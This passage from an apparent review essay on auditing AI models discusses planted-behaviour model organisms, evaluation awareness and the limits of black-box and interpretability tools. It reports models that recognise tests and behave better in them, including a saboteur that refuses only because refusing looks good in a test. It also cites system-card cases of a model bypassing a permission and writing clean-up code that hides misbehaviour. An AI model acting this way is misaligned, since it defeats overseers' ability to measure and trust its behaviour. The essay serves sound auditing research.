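All these games use artificial models, and how researchers make them can affect which tools seem to work. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retrained 80 publicly available models that each followed a hidden decision rule, keeping the rules and changing only the training method. The original models had lost some of their ability to chat, and their written reasoning was easy to tell apart from that of the model they came from.

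The researchers then tried nine interpretability tools on both sets. One was the logit lens, which reads a middle layer as if it were the last one and shows which words the model would predict at that point. The lens tended to improve most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. In another set of 19 models, the correlation between the lens's success and a model's score on a test of general knowledge was 0.76. Careless training can therefore make an internal tool look worse than it would on an undamaged model.

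Other side effects work in the opposite direction. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training leaves readable traces in a model's activations, which may make a planted behaviour easier to find than one that developed gradually in ordinary training. These effects probably don't cancel out exactly, so the exact percentages from any one game shouldn't carry much weight.

A planted behaviour may also be too weak to test an auditor fairly. *AuditBench* reports that all 56 of its models show their planted behaviour more than the original model does. But *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) set a stricter standard in advance for 13 AuditBench models. Each had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an unmodified Qwen3-14B. Only seven passed. The 13 were probably the benchmark's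 smaller, Qwen-based models, which weren't used for its main results. Still, if a model rarely shows its planted behaviour, an auditor's failure to find it doesn't necessarily mean the auditor's tool is bad.

### Behaviour in tests and in use

The saboteurs were easy to catch partly because they misbehaved during the audit. Some misbehaviour is so rare that an audit will probably miss it. If a model does something in one conversation out of 100,000, an audit of 2,100 conversations has about a 2% chance of including it. The same model would do it about ten times a day if it had a million conversations daily. Auditors improve their chances by choosing situations likely to provoke misbehaviour, as long as they guess the right kind of situation.

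A model may also recognise that someone is testing it. In one of Treutlein and colleagues' transcripts, an employee presses a saboteur to release another AI model without permission. The saboteur wonders in its written reasoning whether the situation is real or a test, notes that refusing would look good if it was a test, and then refuses. Someone who saw only the refusal would count it in the model's favour.

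*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews research showing that the most advanced models, when asked, can tell records of tests from records of real use well above chance. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real cases, but recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers will then measure a misbehaviour rate of 2% and won't be able to tell from the results that the real rate is higher.

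Developers usually measure how often a model recognises that it is being tested by having another language model read its reasoning and count the mentions of a test. That count misses any recognition the model doesn't write down. Some researchers study this unwritten recognition with a model that adds type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, when it thinks it is being tested. If the labels appear but the reasoning never mentions a test, the model has recognised one without writing it down. Outside researchers often can't count the mentions because they lack access to the reasoning. *Propensity Inference* (2026) had consistent access to the reasoning of only some of the models it studied, and had to leave out the rest.

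It isn't clear how much recognition changes behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes conflicting results:

- Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that written awareness of a test had little effect on how open models behaved on benchmarks.
- Aranguri and Bloom found that it made one model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more requests on a safety benchmark.
- Schoen and colleagues found that reasoning about being tested made models take fewer covert actions. Some of the apparent benefit of training against scheming may therefore come from models that have become better at noticing tests.

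The same review mentions a case where training models on documents about how tests work made them score as safer, even though they wrote nothing that showed awareness of being tested.

Access to a model's internals allows an experiment that questioning alone does not. Researchers can find a direction in the activations that corresponds to thinking "this is a test", weaken it, and run the test again. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Abdelnabi and Salem did something similar in 2025, and safety-related behaviour changed. But the size and even the direction of the change varied between models, so there is no standard correction for test scores.

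### Is black-box access enough?

Stephen Casper and his colleagues argued that it isn't in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, two years before most of these results. They listed five problems:

- A system has far too many possible inputs to test, so auditors have to guess which ones matter and can miss rare failures.
- Auditors can't study the parts separately, for instance the model without the filter that screens its answers.
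- Results depend on the questions. A developer who knows the tests can fix the behaviour they cover and leave the underlying flaw.
- Explanations worked out from the outside are often wrong, and so are models' explanations of themselves.
- Finding a failure from outside gives little help in repairing it.

Casper and colleagues also described what deeper access adds. If an auditor worries that a model panders to users' politics, the most they can do from outside is try examples and find no pandering. With the internals, they could check whether the activations contain any information about the user's politics. If they don't, the model has nothing to base its pandering on. Casper and colleagues also argued that training a model further can expose hidden abilities, and that training data and documentation help auditors choose better tests. For developers who fear leaks, they suggested that auditors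 work on site, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors do at nuclear facilities.

Soon afterwards, the blogger mathbabe, who audits algorithms professionally, replied in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024). She wrote that audits should decide whether something is going wrong, and that the people who fix it should work out why. Someone doing both jobs would have a conflict of interest, since they might look only for problems that are easy to fix. She also rejected the idea that auditors have to guess at inputs, because her audits use all the available historical records of how a system treated real people.

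Her argument works well for a system that has been making decisions about loans or medical care for years, where the harm appears in the records. A new language model has no such history, and the Cedar model's poor scores, though a record of its behaviour, would have misled anyone who took them at face value. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* takes a middle position, treating black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and examining when auditors need more.

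The later games suggest that auditors need to be able to train a model when it may be hiding an ability, as Casper and colleagues said. Their case for giving auditors training data also looks stronger now that Anthropic's agents have found it so useful. The results are less favourable to interpretability tools, which in AuditBench added little to ordinary chat and often made the agent's guesses worse. However, AuditBench's best black-box tools need an interface that accepts plain text and lets the auditor write in the model's or the user's place. An auditor with only a chat window can't use them, so "black-box" also covers a wide range of access.

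White-box access can also leave out information needed to tell two systems apart. In a five-unit network studied by He and colleagues, two units were never recorded. The recordings, however long, depended only on the product of those two units' reliabilities, so reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.4 looked the same as 0.5 and 0.64, since both products are 0.32. Setting one of the hidden units by hand and observing the result was enough to distinguish such cases. But in theory, someone could plant behaviour that no efficient inspection would find, even with access to every weight.

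### Internal evidence in system cards

A system card is a developer's published report on a model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's agents supplied some of the behavioural evidence for its Claude 4 card in 2025. One agent, which holds hundreds of conversations in parallel, found seven of ten planted behaviours in a trial. Anthropic's recent cards also use internal evidence, mostly for questions that no test can settle. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, some of them at Anthropic, give two examples in *Would This Change Your Answer?* (2026). In one card, Anthropic said that a model had viewed its bypass of a permission as a legitimate strategy, and in another that a model knew its clean-up code was hiding misbehaviour.

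Karvonen and colleagues tested whether the tools behind such claims help explain behaviour. They collected surprising model behaviours, such as a coding mistake, and checked what caused each one by editing the prompt and sampling 30 new responses. For instance, if misleading parameter names caused the mistake, renaming the parameters should prevent it. They then gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. Some copies could also use an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder or a natural-language autoencoder, which turns activations into a written description.

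None of the tools improved the predictions. This was true for two target models and three families of predictor, and after several attempts to make the predictors use the tools better. The tools' output usually mentioned both the behaviour and the feature of the prompt that caused it, but the transcript already showed both. It almost never stated that one caused the other. (The experiments were useful in another way. Two Qwen models trained on the results became much better at predicting whether removing a hint from a question would change their own answer, although their training had included no such hints.)

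Written descriptions of activations can also be false. A natural-language autoencoder learns to write descriptions from which the activations can be rebuilt, which rewards telling one set of activations from another more than it rewards truth. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that true descriptions beat descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons, but beat fluent versions of themselves with one or more false claims added only 56–64% of the time, where chance is 50%. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced the number of false claims and improved results on auditing tasks, such as detecting that a hint had misled a model. But they found that training the tool for longer made it worse at some of these tasks.

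Karvonen and colleagues still think the tools are worth using, because an unprompted mention of concealment in a reading can be a valuable lead. Their test also covered simpler behaviours than those in system cards, and situations where anyone could find the answer by rerunning the model. But they point out that most case studies in system cards don't compare the tools' findings with what someone could learn from the transcript alone, so readers can't tell how much the internals added. They recommend treating claims about causes as suggestive until an experiment confirms them. The claim about the permission is reassuring only if the model would have stopped had it thought the bypass was wrong. A developer could test that by adding an explicit ban on the bypass to the prompt and rerunning the task, although the ban might also make the model suspect a test.
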